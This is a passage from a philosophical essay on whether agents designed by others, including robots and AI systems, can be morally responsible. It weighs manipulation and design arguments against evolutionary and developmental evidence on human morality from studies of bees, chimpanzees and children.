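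The judgment is harder to avoid with a later pair of Mele's characters, Chuck and Sally, described in De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024). Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when young but had misgivings, and he freely set out to get rid of those misgivings. He is now a murderer. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists erased her values one night and implanted Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, is surprised by the desire, finds nothing in her values against it, and kills him that afternoon. Many people blame Chuck but not Sally.

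Two variations on Sally's story help to explain why she seems not to be responsible. In the first, a freak electromagnetic storm changes Natalie in the same way the psychologists changed Sally. If Natalie isn't responsible either, the psychologists' intentions can't be what excuses Sally. In the second, Paru is manipulated like Sally but lives in a world that isn't deterministic, so until the last moment she might kill one neighbour, kill his twin or pass out. Paru seems no more responsible than Sally, which suggests that determinism isn't what excuses Sally, and that adding randomness to a machine's decisions would not make it responsible.

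All three women lost an earlier character that would have ruled out the killing, whereas a newly built machine has no earlier character to lose. These cases therefore count against holding a machine responsible after someone has overwritten its earlier values, but they provide little evidence about a machine that has only ever had the values its makers gave it.

### People designed from the start

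Mele's zygote case involves no earlier self. *The Zygote Argument remixed* (Fischer, 2011) quotes the case. A goddess called Diana knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and its laws. She assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary, choosing each atom so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up mentally healthy, deliberates well and has excellent self-control. If he has any values he cannot give up, they play no part in the act.

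Mele uses this story to build an argument that determinism rules out responsibility for everybody. The first premise is that Ernie is not responsible for anything, because of how Diana made his zygote. The second is that in a deterministic universe, no difference that matters separates his zygote from anyone else's. Mele himself is undecided about the first premise.

Fischer rejects the argument by starting from an ordinary couple. John and Mary use contraception, it fails, and they have Ernie. Nobody would think that the failed contraception affects whether Ernie is to blame for something he does at thirty. Fischer then changes the story in steps. First the couple want a baby, then they want a particular kind of baby, and finally they have sex at a precise moment to bring about that very act. None of these changes seems to affect Ernie's responsibility, and it is hard to see why replacing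 the couple with the goddess Diana should. Fischer admits that the reasoning also works in reverse, since someone who starts with Diana will carry their doubts over to John and Mary. He calls the result a stalemate.

Neither outcome helps the origin argument much. If Ernie is responsible, then a designed agent can be responsible. If he is not, and Mele's second step is right, then ordinary people in a deterministic universe are not responsible either, and machines lack no responsibility that we have. Mickelson takes the story to show that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself, but no human being has done that either. To use Ernie against machines but not humans, a critic has to find something about design that removes responsibility and is absent from ordinary conception.

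Derk Pereboom uses four cases to argue that no such difference exists. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He endorses the desires he acts on and can regulate his conduct by moral reasons. McKenna's *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (2014) summarises the cases as follows.

- In Case 1, neuroscientists made Plum and control his reasoning from moment to moment by a technology like radio.
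- In Case 2, they programmed him at the start to reason in a mostly selfish way and cannot control him directly.
- In Case 3, his home and community trained him to reason that way when he was too young to resist.
- In Case 4, he had a normal upbringing, but determinism is true.

Pereboom argues that Plum is plainly not responsible in Case 1 and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects responsibility, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. The step from Case 2 to Case 3, from programming to upbringing, is the important one for comparing machines with people. Case 1 is a more doubtful starting point. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that such direct manipulation destroys intentional agency itself, so the killing would not really be Plum's act. This objection would not help to distinguish the programmed Plum of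 Case 2 from the badly brought-up Plum of Case 3.

### Whether the past counts in its own right

Compatibilists can answer such arguments in two ways. In what McKenna calls a soft-line reply, they agree that the manipulated person is not responsible and look for a difference between that person and the rest of us. In a hard-line reply, they deny that the manipulation excuses the person.

McKenna generally recommends the hard line because whenever a compatibilist names a difference, an opponent can rewrite the story to remove it. To prevent this, the compatibilist would need a principled reason why nobody could artificially replicate the causes of a free act, and McKenna sees no convincing one. He then works through Pereboom's series in reverse. The Plum of Case 4 can feel remorse, resent an insult and take part in moral life like anyone else, so an open-minded person should not rule out that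 he is responsible, nor assume that he is. If neighbouring cases are alike, the question should stay open in Case 1 too. McKenna concludes only that it is not clear that even the manipulated Plum lacks responsibility. Moore objects that hard-line replies like this one put too much weight on the agent's own perspective.

Harry Frankfurt gives the best-known account on which history does not matter. People have desires about their desires. One smoker may want a cigarette but wish to be rid of that desire, while another is happy to have it. For Frankfurt, people act freely when they act on desires they identify with, however they came to have them. Frankfurt writes, in a passage Gudmunsen quotes, that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". Gary Watson agrees, and sees no reason why being determined by another person's purposes should threaten freedom more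 than being determined by nature. He suspects that a sinister history seems to excuse someone only when we leave out what sort of person it produced.

This makes Sally as blameworthy as Chuck on the morning after the operation, which many people find hard to accept. According to De Marco and Cyr, McKenna tries to soften this result by holding that victims of manipulation are fully responsible for what they do afterwards but are responsible for fewer things, because they had no part in forming the character they act from. A new machine might have this narrower responsibility, and so might an eighteen-year-old, whose character is still mostly other people's work. In both cases, the responsibility could grow as the agent reshaped its own character.

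Historical accounts are either negative or positive. Mele's is negative because it only rules out certain kinds of past. Fischer and Mark Ravizza's is positive because it requires the agent to have taken responsibility, at some point, for the process that produces its actions. To do this, the agent must come to see itself as the source of what it does, accept that others may fairly praise or blame it for those actions, and base these beliefs on evidence. Children usually learn to take responsibility in this way as adults respond to what they do. Fischer's *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) still defends a positive condition against Mele's negative one.

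In a 1987 essay, Donald Davidson imagined an agent with no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, appears to recognise his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson used the story to isolate the role of history in meaning. He denied that Swampman recognised anyone or had any thoughts, because it had never encountered the things its words were supposed to be about.

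Suppose that Swampman, an hour old, shoves a stranger aside to get into the house. Frankfurt's account implies that he is to blame if he acts on desires he identifies with. He may also meet Mele's condition, provided that the shove did not come from a value he could never give up. Fischer and Ravizza could not blame him until he had taken responsibility. If Davidson is right, Swampman did not even intend to shove anyone, though he might become able to form such intentions as he got to know people and houses.

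Ruth Millikan similarly argues that an accidental double would lack beliefs and intentions, because it has the wrong evolutionary history. She defines what a trait is for by the past effects that explain why it was kept. Her view is closer to the strict version of the origin argument than anything in Mele or Fischer, but it makes evolution matter to thought in general, not to responsibility in particular. Someone who relied on it could not grant a machine beliefs and intentions and then deny that it was responsible for acting on them.

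### Hakli and Mäkelä on robots with every capacity

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, two philosophers at the University of Helsinki, combine those moves, relying on Mele. They point out that most arguments against robot responsibility name some capacity that responsibility needs and say that robots lack it, so engineers could respond by adding it to the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that robots are conscious, have emotions, reflect on their values and adopt the ones they think reasons support best. They argue that such robots may still not be responsible, because someone engineered these capacities.

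The argument relies on Mele's idea of compulsion. A value can be compelled only if it is practically unsheddable, meaning that the agent's own psychology prevents it from bringing about conditions in which it could give up the value or greatly weaken it. People who deliberately make one of their own values unsheddable still count as holding it authentically, but a value is not authentically theirs if the compulsion came from elsewhere. Mele also considers a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values. There was no earlier agent whose values the devil could override, but Mele thinks the new agent's values could still reasonably count as compelled. He calls them "compelled innate pro-attitudes", where a pro-attitude is any desire, value or preference in favour of something.

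Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots are in the same position as the devil's creature. Engineers give a robot its basic aims, and it seems unable to get rid of them. This undermines the robot's responsibility for any action that stems from those aims, however thoughtfully it pursues them.

Hakli and Mäkelä do not think learning changes this. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well on a reward function, which assigns a number to each result. A robot that learns this way may surprise its designers. But Hakli and Mäkelä argue that it needs some objective before it can learn, because without one it would have no motivation to learn or do anything else. They treat the reward function as a pro-attitude that guides all of the robot's later development. This is questionable because the function belongs to the training process, and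 a finished system may not want what its training rewarded.

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots, as products of engineering, cannot be autonomous in the way responsibility requires. This is a stronger claim than the earlier paper's, which was that the capacities may not be enough. They add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they also cannot carry part of the responsibility in a team with people.

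### Whether evolution compels people too

Near the end of their 2016 paper, Hakli and Mäkelä concede that the robot need not have been programmed by another agent, because Mele's idea of compulsion does not require the source to be an agent. They probably need this concession, since otherwise their argument would not cover a robot whose aims came from a lightning strike. But it causes trouble for the whole argument, because evolution also gives people values that nobody chose. People are born with a taste for sugar, a fear of danger and a need for company, and they develop a strong urge to protect their babies. Many of these are as hard to shed as any value in a robot.

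A mother who steals medicine for her sick child, for example, acts from a love rooted in an inherited disposition. She did not arrange to have this love, and she could not bring herself to take a pill that would end it. If this makes her love compelled, she is not responsible for the theft or for her years of caring for the child. If it does not, Hakli and Mäkelä need to explain how the robot's case differs from hers, and given their concession, they cannot answer that the robot's values came from an agent.

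They do address the objection that genes and upbringing determine people too. They reply that what matters is the kind of determination, not being determined as such. Gudmunsen points out that this misses the difficulty, because the objector can accept that determined people are responsible and still ask for a condition that excludes designed agents but not people.

A better defence is that evolved drives explain only some of what we do. A person might not be autonomous in wanting sugar but could still be autonomous in choosing a career. However, Hakli and Mäkelä count a robot's later aims against its autonomy because those aims grew out of its first one. A baby also needs to find some things rewarding, such as milk, warmth and faces, before it can learn anything, and its adult interests grow out of these. The same reasoning would therefore count against nearly everyone's autonomy.

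The ability to revise one's values looks like a more promising way to separate people from robots. In Hakli and Mäkelä's example, the son of a domineering soldier takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uneasy, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change in this way, and give the odd example of a factory robot that tires of its job and takes up mathematics.

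The son does reject the values his father instilled in him, but he does so by relying on another value that he presumably did not choose. He is uneasy about killing because he already has some sympathy for its victims. A robot with several aims could do the same, for example by dropping its loyalty to an employer because of a deeper concern for the people that employer was hurting. Hakli and Mäkelä have also already granted that their robots reflect critically and adopt the values that reasons best support. A robot that can do this can give up at least some of its values, and one that cannot lacks a capacity that people have.

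Relying on revision also has a more general problem. An agent's ability to revise its values is a fact about what it is like now. If this ability is what separates the son from the robot, engineers could in principle give it to the robot, and the robot's origin would matter only because robots with that origin usually lack the ability. Hakli and Mäkelä meant to go beyond this instrumental reading of the origin argument.

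### Design as giving something a function

One could also argue that design excuses because an agent did the designing. This requires an account of what designing is. Gudmunsen's 2023 thesis defines it as intentionally making or modifying physical material so that the resulting system has a function that explains much of what it does. A doctor who changes one gene in a human zygote to protect the future person from cancer has not designed that person, because the change explains very little of how they will live. An artificial system is designed in the full sense, since its only function is the one its makers gave it.

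Dogs are an intermediate case. Breeders selected them over many generations for herding, guarding or company, and Gudmunsen thinks these purposes explain most of a dog's behaviour, so dogs count as designed, though perhaps only just. Balogh's *Probing Networked Agency* (2019) distinguishes dogs from machines on the grounds that breeders and trainers work on an animal that already has a nature of its own, while a machine's nature comes entirely from people. It concludes that a guide dog can bear part of the responsibility for what it does and a machine can bear none.

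That argument relies too heavily on having a nature of one's own, which isn't enough to make a creature responsible. Wolves have a nature that no breeder shaped, and nobody holds a wolf responsible for killing sheep. Balogh also relies on the claim that human coders wrote the robot's software, which isn't true of the weights of a neural network. A company that trains a language model to be polite is a little like the breeder, because it is changing habits the model has already learned from human writing, most of which the company did not write.

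To work out when design destroys autonomy, Gudmunsen adapts a test from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who call a factor the causal source of an act if it has the strongest and most dependable connection with the act. When someone travels home, the source is normally their own decision, because in all sorts of circumstances they would have gone if they had decided to and stayed if they had not. But under this test a pothole might be the source of a crash even though the driver was culpably distracted, and the driver would then escape blame. Gudmunsen therefore counts only other agents, so that you are not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is its causal source, but genes, weather and luck do not take your autonomy away.

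This gives Hakli and Mäkelä a reason, which their argument lacked, to treat evolution differently from engineering. But it also implies that people remain responsible when a storm changes their values. Natalie is therefore to blame for her killing and Sally is not, though they woke up with the same desires and neither could have prevented the change. Gudmunsen accepts this kind of result. Yet it is hard to believe that Natalie's guilt could depend on whether anyone had arranged the storm, especially since he agrees with Fischer that the arranger's intentions are irrelevant.

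According to the thesis, every existing artificial system fails the test, including those made by ordinary machine learning, because the designers' choices best explain its actions. Gudmunsen argues that telling engineers to aim for an autonomous machine would not help, since they would still have to design its parts, and each part would shape what it did. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, is more hopeful. He agrees that design resembles covert manipulation, but allows that a design might be so abstract that its influence would be too weak to excuse the machine.

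Courtenage also says that you may still be responsible if someone secretly limits your options but you freely pick one you really want, though not if they change what you are able to want. This distinction weakens Gudmunsen's point about parts. A machine that cannot fly because it has no wings has fewer options, as we do, and this doesn't seem to make it less responsible. Only the parts that shape what it values should count against its responsibility.

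*Designing responsible agents* (Gudmunsen 2025) reviews the main philosophical replies to cases like Ernie's and argues that a designed agent can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. The theories differ in how tightly they constrain the designer. A designer who follows Frankfurt only has to build the right psychology, while one who accepts the condition in the thesis has to give up control over what the agent will do, which is why Gudmunsen favours letting artificial agents evolve.

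### A helpful system that refuses an order

Suppose that a company trains an AI system to be helpful by rewarding replies that human raters find useful, and a pharmacy buys the system to manage stock. The manager orders it to change the expiry dates on a batch of insulin so that the pharmacy can sell the batch. The system refuses, explains that weakened insulin could endanger people with diabetes, and offers to find another supplier. Suppose also that it has every capacity that Hakli and Mäkelä grant their robots. Does the system deserve credit for how it responded?

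It does on Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts, so long as it refused because of values it identifies with, whatever the company's reasons for training it that way. Dana Nelkin, who thinks that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, would probably agree. De Marco and Cyr report that she would praise even Chuck if manipulators made him kind and he then did good deeds, although many people think he would deserve no credit. McKenna's reasoning supports the weaker claim that being designed would not by itself disqualify the system.

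Fischer and Ravizza require the refusal to come from a process that responds to reasons and that the system has made its own. The first condition is fairly easy to check, because a system that responds to reasons should be willing to correct the printed dates if they were a clerical error. The second depends on how the system came to regard itself as responsible. If the company only drilled it to say "I take responsibility", the belief does not rest on evidence. The belief might rest on evidence if the system formed it by seeing what its decisions did to people and how they reacted. Parents also teach children to say sorry before the children understand why, so early drilling need not prevent the system from later making the process its own.

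Hakli and Mäkelä would deny the system credit, because its concern for patients grew out of an aim that engineers gave it. The condition in Gudmunsen's thesis gives the same result for a different reason. If the system had agreed to change the dates during testing, the company would have retrained it until it refused, so the company's choice is the more dependable cause of the refusal. Courtenage could give the system more credit if the designers specified only "be helpful", but not if they trained it on thousands of refusals much like this one. Pereboom would say that the system does not deserve praise in the basic sense, and that a human pharmacist who refused the same order would not deserve it either if determinism is true.

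Mele's condition is the hardest to apply. The system disobeyed the manager without giving up anything it was trained to value, since keeping bad insulin away from patients is a way of being helpful. Its refusal therefore doesn't show that it can shed its aims, as the mercenary did. To be sure of meeting the condition, engineers would have to make the system able to stop caring about patients, or keep that concern from affecting its decisions. Few pharmacies would want such a system, and we don't usually think less of a human pharmacist who could never stop caring about her patients.

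## Evidence on how human responsibility evolved and develops in children

According to Premise 1 of the origin argument, human responsibility comes partly from our ancestors and partly from the people who bring us up. A pharmacist who could never stop caring about her patients, for example, owes that concern to both. Biologists and psychologists have a good deal of evidence for this premise, some of which also bears on whether such a history could happen only once.

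### Darwin's bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1874), Charles Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect came close to ours. Social instincts make an animal enjoy company and feel some sympathy for its companions, and a growing intellect lets it remember what it has done. He reasoned that hunger passes quickly and is hard to recall vividly, while attachment to companions is always present. An animal that deserted a companion for a meal will therefore remember doing so when it is no longer hungry but still feels the attachment, and it will be dissatisfied with itself. Darwin's example is a swallow that flies south and leaves her late-hatched chicks to starve. If she had a human memory, he thought, she would feel remorse as soon as the urge to migrate was over. Language then lets a community tell its members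 what it expects of them, and habit makes them readier to comply.

Darwin thought that different consciences could require different conduct. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. These people would still have a conscience, because they would feel that they ought to have followed one impulse rather than another.

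The passage supports the claim that a moral sense could arise again in a species unrelated to us, with duties that depend on how that species lived. If responsibility is defined by its function, Darwin's intelligent bee could be responsible in the same sense as we are while disagreeing with us about nearly everything it ought to do. But Darwin gives no reason to expect a conscience in an intelligent animal without social instincts.

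The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would want a milder way of controlling the population. An animal that could reason about its duties might therefore reject some of them. Darwin replied that humans had often controlled their population by killing infant girls. This shows that intelligence does not guarantee mildness, but many societies that once accepted infanticide later condemned it, which gives Sidgwick some support. It is still unclear how far consciences with different origins would converge.

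### How natural selection can favour helping

A worker bee that stings an intruder usually dies, and most workers never reproduce, so it is not obvious how natural selection could favour their behaviour. The biologist William Hamilton gave an explanation in 1964, which biologists call kin selection. A gene can spread by making its carriers help relatives, because relatives are likely to carry copies of it. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when

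*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that they share a given gene through recent common descent. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose that an animal gives up one offspring so that another animal can have three more. If the other animal is a full sibling, *rb* is 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours the sacrifice. If it is a cousin, *rb* is only 0.375, and selection works against it.

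Relatedness can also explain a kind of policing in which honeybee workers destroy most of the eggs that other workers lay. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are half-sisters. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4, but to a half-sister's sons it is only 1/8. The policing looks like enforcing a rule, but the bees don't have to know that a rule exists. Gudmunsen notes that biologists disagree about how much of the behaviour of social insects kin selection explains.

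Unrelated animals can gain by helping each other. If each gives up 1 unit to give the other 3, both end up 2 ahead. An animal that takes the help and gives nothing back ends up 3 ahead, so reciprocity lasts only if helpers stop helping cheats. Reputation extends reciprocity to strangers, because someone who has heard how you treated others can decide whether to deal with you. Punishment makes cheating less rewarding, but the punisher usually loses something by punishing while the whole group benefits, so it is tempting to leave the job to someone else.

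These explanations concern how behaviour affects reproduction, not what motivates it. They cover both a bee that stings by reflex and a father who runs into traffic after his child out of love, though he could have hesitated. They are not specific to humans, and researchers have evolved cooperation in simple robots.

### What chimpanzees and humans add

Gudmunsen compares bees, chimpanzees and people to describe how humans came to respond to moral reasons, drawing mainly on the philosophers Richard Joyce and Philip Kitcher. Bees have only fixed dispositions to help. He counts these as a crude response to moral reasons because the bee gives up its own interests for others, but a bee cannot adapt to a new kind of moral situation.

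Chimpanzees also have emotions, some grasp of what others want, and the ability to be torn between two desires. Their anger or sympathy depends on who did what to whom, so they can respond to many more features of a situation than bees can. In one of Kitcher's examples, a chimpanzee is about to strip the leaves from a branch and eat them when it notices an ally nearby. It hesitates, then, with its face turned away, stiffly pushes a small bunch of leaves towards the ally.

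Kitcher thinks this sort of conflict made morality useful. Apes that sometimes sympathise with one another and sometimes grab what they can will often quarrel. Normative guidance, the ability to follow a rule against a present desire, would have made life in such groups steadier. At first our ancestors may have obeyed only because they feared punishment, as some chimpanzees seem to do. Over time they could discuss the rules and come to care about them for other reasons.

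Joyce sets a higher standard for moral judgment. An ape can be unwilling to hit a companion without judging that hitting is wrong. To make that judgment, it would need the concept of something being forbidden, which Joyce thinks probably requires language. He suggests that moral judgments evolved partly because they strengthen self-control. Someone who regards breaking a promise as forbidden is less likely to give in to temptation than someone who merely dislikes the idea.

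Concepts also let people respond to reasons that no emotion would have made them notice. Gudmunsen's example is understanding why it would be wrong to cut off a hospital's electricity to keep the power on in a mansion. People can follow a rule against this without feeling anything at that moment, although he thinks such rules grew out of older emotions.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who studied apes and children for many years, gives a more detailed history, in which morality evolved in two steps. First, early humans came to depend on finding food together. Anyone who took too much of the catch had trouble finding a partner later, so selection favoured people who treated their partners as equals and held each other to a joint plan. Then, as groups grew larger and competed with one another, people extended this attitude to their whole group and felt bound by norms about how "we" do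 things, even when dealing with members they had never met. Tomasello (2025) adds in *Agency and Intentionality* that these forms of joint agency allowed humans to build the cultures in which their most complex social capacities develop. If so, the social part of premise 1 depends on the evolutionary part.

### Comparing children with chimpanzees

Tomasello's account predicts that young children will share more equally after working together than after a windfall, and that chimpanzees will not. Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011), in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, tested this with pairs of two- and three-year-olds. In the main condition, two children had to pull both ends of a rope at once to bring four marbles within reach. The apparatus then gave three marbles to one child and one to the other. In the last of three experiments, 24 pairs of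 three-year-olds knew they would play only one round, so the child with three marbles had no need to keep the partner happy for another. Of the children who received three marbles, 75% handed one over to make the shares equal after pulling together, compared with 25% after each child had pulled a separate rope. The children worked in both conditions, so effort alone cannot explain the difference.

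Twelve chimpanzees used a more complicated device with grapes. One grape rolled onto a see-saw between two rooms, and the chimpanzee that already had more could tip the see-saw either way. When its partner could not reach the see-saw, the chimpanzee with more took the grape in 98% of trials. When it could not get the grape for itself, it tipped the see-saw to send the grape to its partner in 17% of trials. Whether the pair had worked together made no reliable difference in any version.

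Hamann and colleagues call these results indirect support for the idea that equal sharing evolved through foraging together. But Science News' *Kids share, chimps stash* mentions an earlier finding that pairs of capuchin monkeys share food, though unequally, after pulling in a tray together. Capuchins are less closely related to us than chimpanzees are, so a link between working together and sharing may have evolved more than once.

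Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, tested whether being watched changes behavior. The experiment involved 96 five-year-olds, with 24 in each condition. In one task, children had to complete a sticker sheet that was missing one star, with another child's full sheet left on the table. They took the other child's star in 24% of trials when alone but in only 4% when a child they did not know well was watching. In a second task, children could give away a spare sticker. They did so in 11% of trials when alone and 28% when watched, but this difference was not statistically significant.

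Fourteen chimpanzees could pull a rope to deprive another chimpanzee of food or, in a separate task, to provide it. They took food away in 23% of trials when alone and 20% when a high-ranking male was watching, and they provided it about equally often in both conditions. However, children who stole in their version of the task gained a sticker, while the chimpanzees only moved the food to where neither animal could reach it. Chimpanzees might care more about being watched when they have something to gain.

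These results also cast some doubt on Gudmunsen's claim that reputation is central to chimpanzee cooperation. Chimpanzees remember how others have treated them. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* describes an experiment in which they were more likely to give food to a partner who had appeared to take a risk by trusting them. But in follow-up studies they did not reward animals they had only seen helping others. This looks like friendship between two individuals, without the wider system of reputation that human groups have.

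### Punishing wrongs done to others

People often want to punish someone who has wronged a stranger. In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012) tested whether chimpanzees do the same. According to National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they’ve been personally wronged*, thirteen chimpanzees took turns in three cages around a box of food. One could pull the food away from its rightful owner, and a third could then open a trapdoor so that the thief lost it. The third chimpanzee could never get the food itself.

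Dominant chimpanzees used the trapdoor against subordinates who had stolen from them. When the victim was another chimpanzee, even a close relative, they opened it no more often than when a human experimenter had removed the food. Frans de Waal, a primatologist who generally emphasised the similarities between apes and people, warned against concluding much from this, because chimpanzees are rarely in a position to take away another's food without getting it for themselves. Early experiments had also failed to find that chimpanzees spontaneously help each other or imitate, but better ones later found both.

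The best-known evidence that human adults will pay to punish others comes from a 2002 experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. They put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money to keep or contribute to a common project. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each member of the group, so contributors got back less than half of each unit they put in, but each member would earn 32 units if all four contributed everything. In some rounds, players could then pay one unit to take three away from another player. Nobody met the same person twice, so punishers could not profit if the people they punished contributed more later. Even so, more than four-fifths of the players punished someone at least once, and contributions rose when punishment was possible.

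Those punishers had lost money themselves because of the people they punished. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, participants could also pay to punish a player who had kept money entrusted by another player. They did so less often than when they were the victim, but they were still more likely to punish if the other player had been treated unfairly, even when the offender would never learn of the punishment. This suggests that they wanted retribution as well as to teach a lesson.

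The desire to punish may begin early. In *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022) showed eight-month-olds animated characters on a screen. When an infant looked steadily at a character, a stone fell and crushed it. Across five experiments with 120 infants, the infants looked more at characters that had behaved antisocially. But they gave up nothing by looking, so this is very different from paying to punish a stranger.

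### Norms in other animals

Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, question whether a sharp boundary separates humans from other animals. They define a norm-like pattern by behaviour rather than the thoughts behind it. A community has such a pattern when its members behave alike and maintain this by rewarding those who conform or penalising those who do not. Even a swarm of Mormon crickets qualifies, because crickets that stop marching get eaten by the ones behind. Andrews and colleagues deliberately use a permissive definition, then compare species by how their members represent a rule, why they follow it and who enforces it.

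Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients. They prefer to eat the clients' mucus, but restrain themselves more when other potential clients are watching. If a female bites a client, her male partner chases her. Female vervet monkeys groom males that take part in fights with other groups and attack males that don't. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* describes chimpanzees that break up fights without taking either side.

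There may be selfish reasons for much of this behaviour. The male cleaner fish loses his own meal when an angry client swims off, and a dominant chimpanzee may dislike the noise of fighting. Andrews and colleagues call the current evidence for animal norms only suggestive, partly because researchers seldom know what happens to an animal that breaks a supposed norm. They also point out that researchers disagree about how often people punish on behalf of strangers outside Western societies and laboratory games, which makes the human side of the comparison less certain than it appears.

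Specialists still disagree about where the boundary between humans and other animals lies. *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, a 2026 review, treats such punishment as unique to humans, while *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model* (2024) reports something similar in rats. The boundary also depends on which sense of responsibility is meant. Other animals may well have forerunners of accountability, since they penalize one another for misbehaving, but answerability has no clear counterpart among them. A female vervet monkey can attack a male for staying out of a fight, but she cannot ask him why, and he cannot offer an excuse. Andrews and colleagues themselves think that only humans probably discuss rules publicly.

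### What one lineage can show

Gudmunsen presents human evolution as only one possible path to responsible agency and sees no reason in principle why an agent would need all the capacities that people have. Still, because no other path has ever worked, he advises engineers who want the best chance of success to imitate human evolution.

Many animals have emotions and complex social lives, so biologists can compare species to see what conditions favour these traits, but human language evolved only once. Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, suggests that a changing climate increased the rewards of cooperation. Joyce suggests that groups became too large for their members to maintain every friendship without talking. Kitcher mentions large-brained babies, who needed more care, and competition between groups. All these things may have contributed, but with only one case to study, nobody can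 separate their effects.

The fact that a moral sense evolved once also does not show that it was unlikely to evolve. The first species able to wonder about its own moral sense would at first be alone, whether or not others followed later. Darwin's prediction of a second moral species therefore remains untested.

Much of the sequence is also inferred from living animals. Researchers use chimpanzees as a stand-in for our ancestors, but the chimpanzee line has been evolving for as long as ours since the two separated, so a habit that today's chimpanzees lack may be one their ancestors lost. Bones and stone tools can show that people hunted together, but they reveal very little about whether the hunters made promises or felt guilty for breaking them. The general claim that our moral capacities evolved is therefore much more secure than Tomasello's two steps or any other detailed account of how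 they did.

### Guilt and an early start on responsibility

Children acquire these capacities within a few years, so psychologists can observe the process directly. In *The Early Emergence of Guilt-Motivated Prosocial Behavior*, Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2016) studied 62 two-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds. They varied who caused a mishap and whether it harmed anyone. In one version, described in The Atlantic, a researcher's tower fell and either the child or another adult seemed to be to blame. Two-year-olds did more to repair the damage when it had harmed someone, regardless of who had caused it. Three-year-olds did the most when they had caused the harm themselves.

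Vaish (2018), in *The prosocial functions of early social emotions*, explains why the experiment needed all these conditions. Guilt combines sympathy for a victim with awareness of having caused the harm, and either one alone could lead a child to fix the tower. By this test, children show sympathy at a younger age than guilt.

Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017) measured pupil widening, a bodily sign of arousal, in 128 children aged two and three. After children accidentally harmed someone, their arousal fell if they could repair the damage but stayed high if somebody else repaired it. When they had not caused the harm, their arousal fell no matter who repaired the damage. Children who had caused the harm apparently wanted to repair it themselves. This fits the bodily part of premise 1, but pupil widening could reflect kinds of agitation other than guilt. The result also does not show that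 a child without the arousal would fail to make amends.

Adults start treating children as responsible before the children have these capacities. They tell a toddler who has grabbed a toy to say sorry, often when the child does not feel sorry. Vaish's review suggests that children learn the form of an apology before they appreciate much of its meaning. Four-year-olds prefer a wrongdoer who says "sorry" to one who does not, while five-year-olds also prefer one who shows remorse without using the word. In the one study that included three-year-olds, an apology did not change how they judged a wrongdoer. In *Agency and Cognitive Development*, Tomasello (2024) writes that children begin to understand norms at three to four years.

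A parent who asks a two-year-old "Why did you hit your brother?" is therefore asking for a justification that the child cannot yet give. The question may still be useful because it teaches the child that other people expect reasons and that a brother's pain is a reason not to hit. If adults held children responsible only once they were fully responsible, many children might never become so. This supports Vargas's and McGeer's idea that blame helps create the agency it is aimed at, and it implies that people can be partly responsible. The parent can build on the sympathy that two-year-olds already feel and on the fact that most of them mind a parent's displeasure.

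Nobody knows how much of the development depends on this treatment. By the time three-year-olds take part in an experiment on guilt, adults have been correcting them for years, and no researcher could raise a comparison group without any blame. Tomasello thinks learning cannot be the whole explanation, because if it were, children could learn anything at any age. He attributes the timing of the development largely to the maturing of mental abilities that evolved for acting with others. If he is right, a machine without those abilities might gain little from being praised and blamed. If upbringing matters more than he thinks, people could give an agent that never evolved part of the history in premise 1.

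## Evidence from patients about feeling and moral conduct

Toddlers usually feel some sympathy and dislike being scolded, and parents rely on both when correcting them. But some people lack particular feelings because of a brain injury, psychopathy or a rare condition that prevents them from feeling pain. Their conduct gives some idea of what those feelings do.

People might need feeling while growing up, to learn what morality requires, or as adults, each time they act on what they have learned. If they need it only for learning, an adult could lose it and remain responsible. It also matters whether a patient lacks moral knowledge or has the knowledge but no motivation to act on it.

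### The somatic marker hypothesis

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who later proposed building machines with feelings, studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. They had normal intelligence and memory but kept making decisions that were bad for them in the long run.

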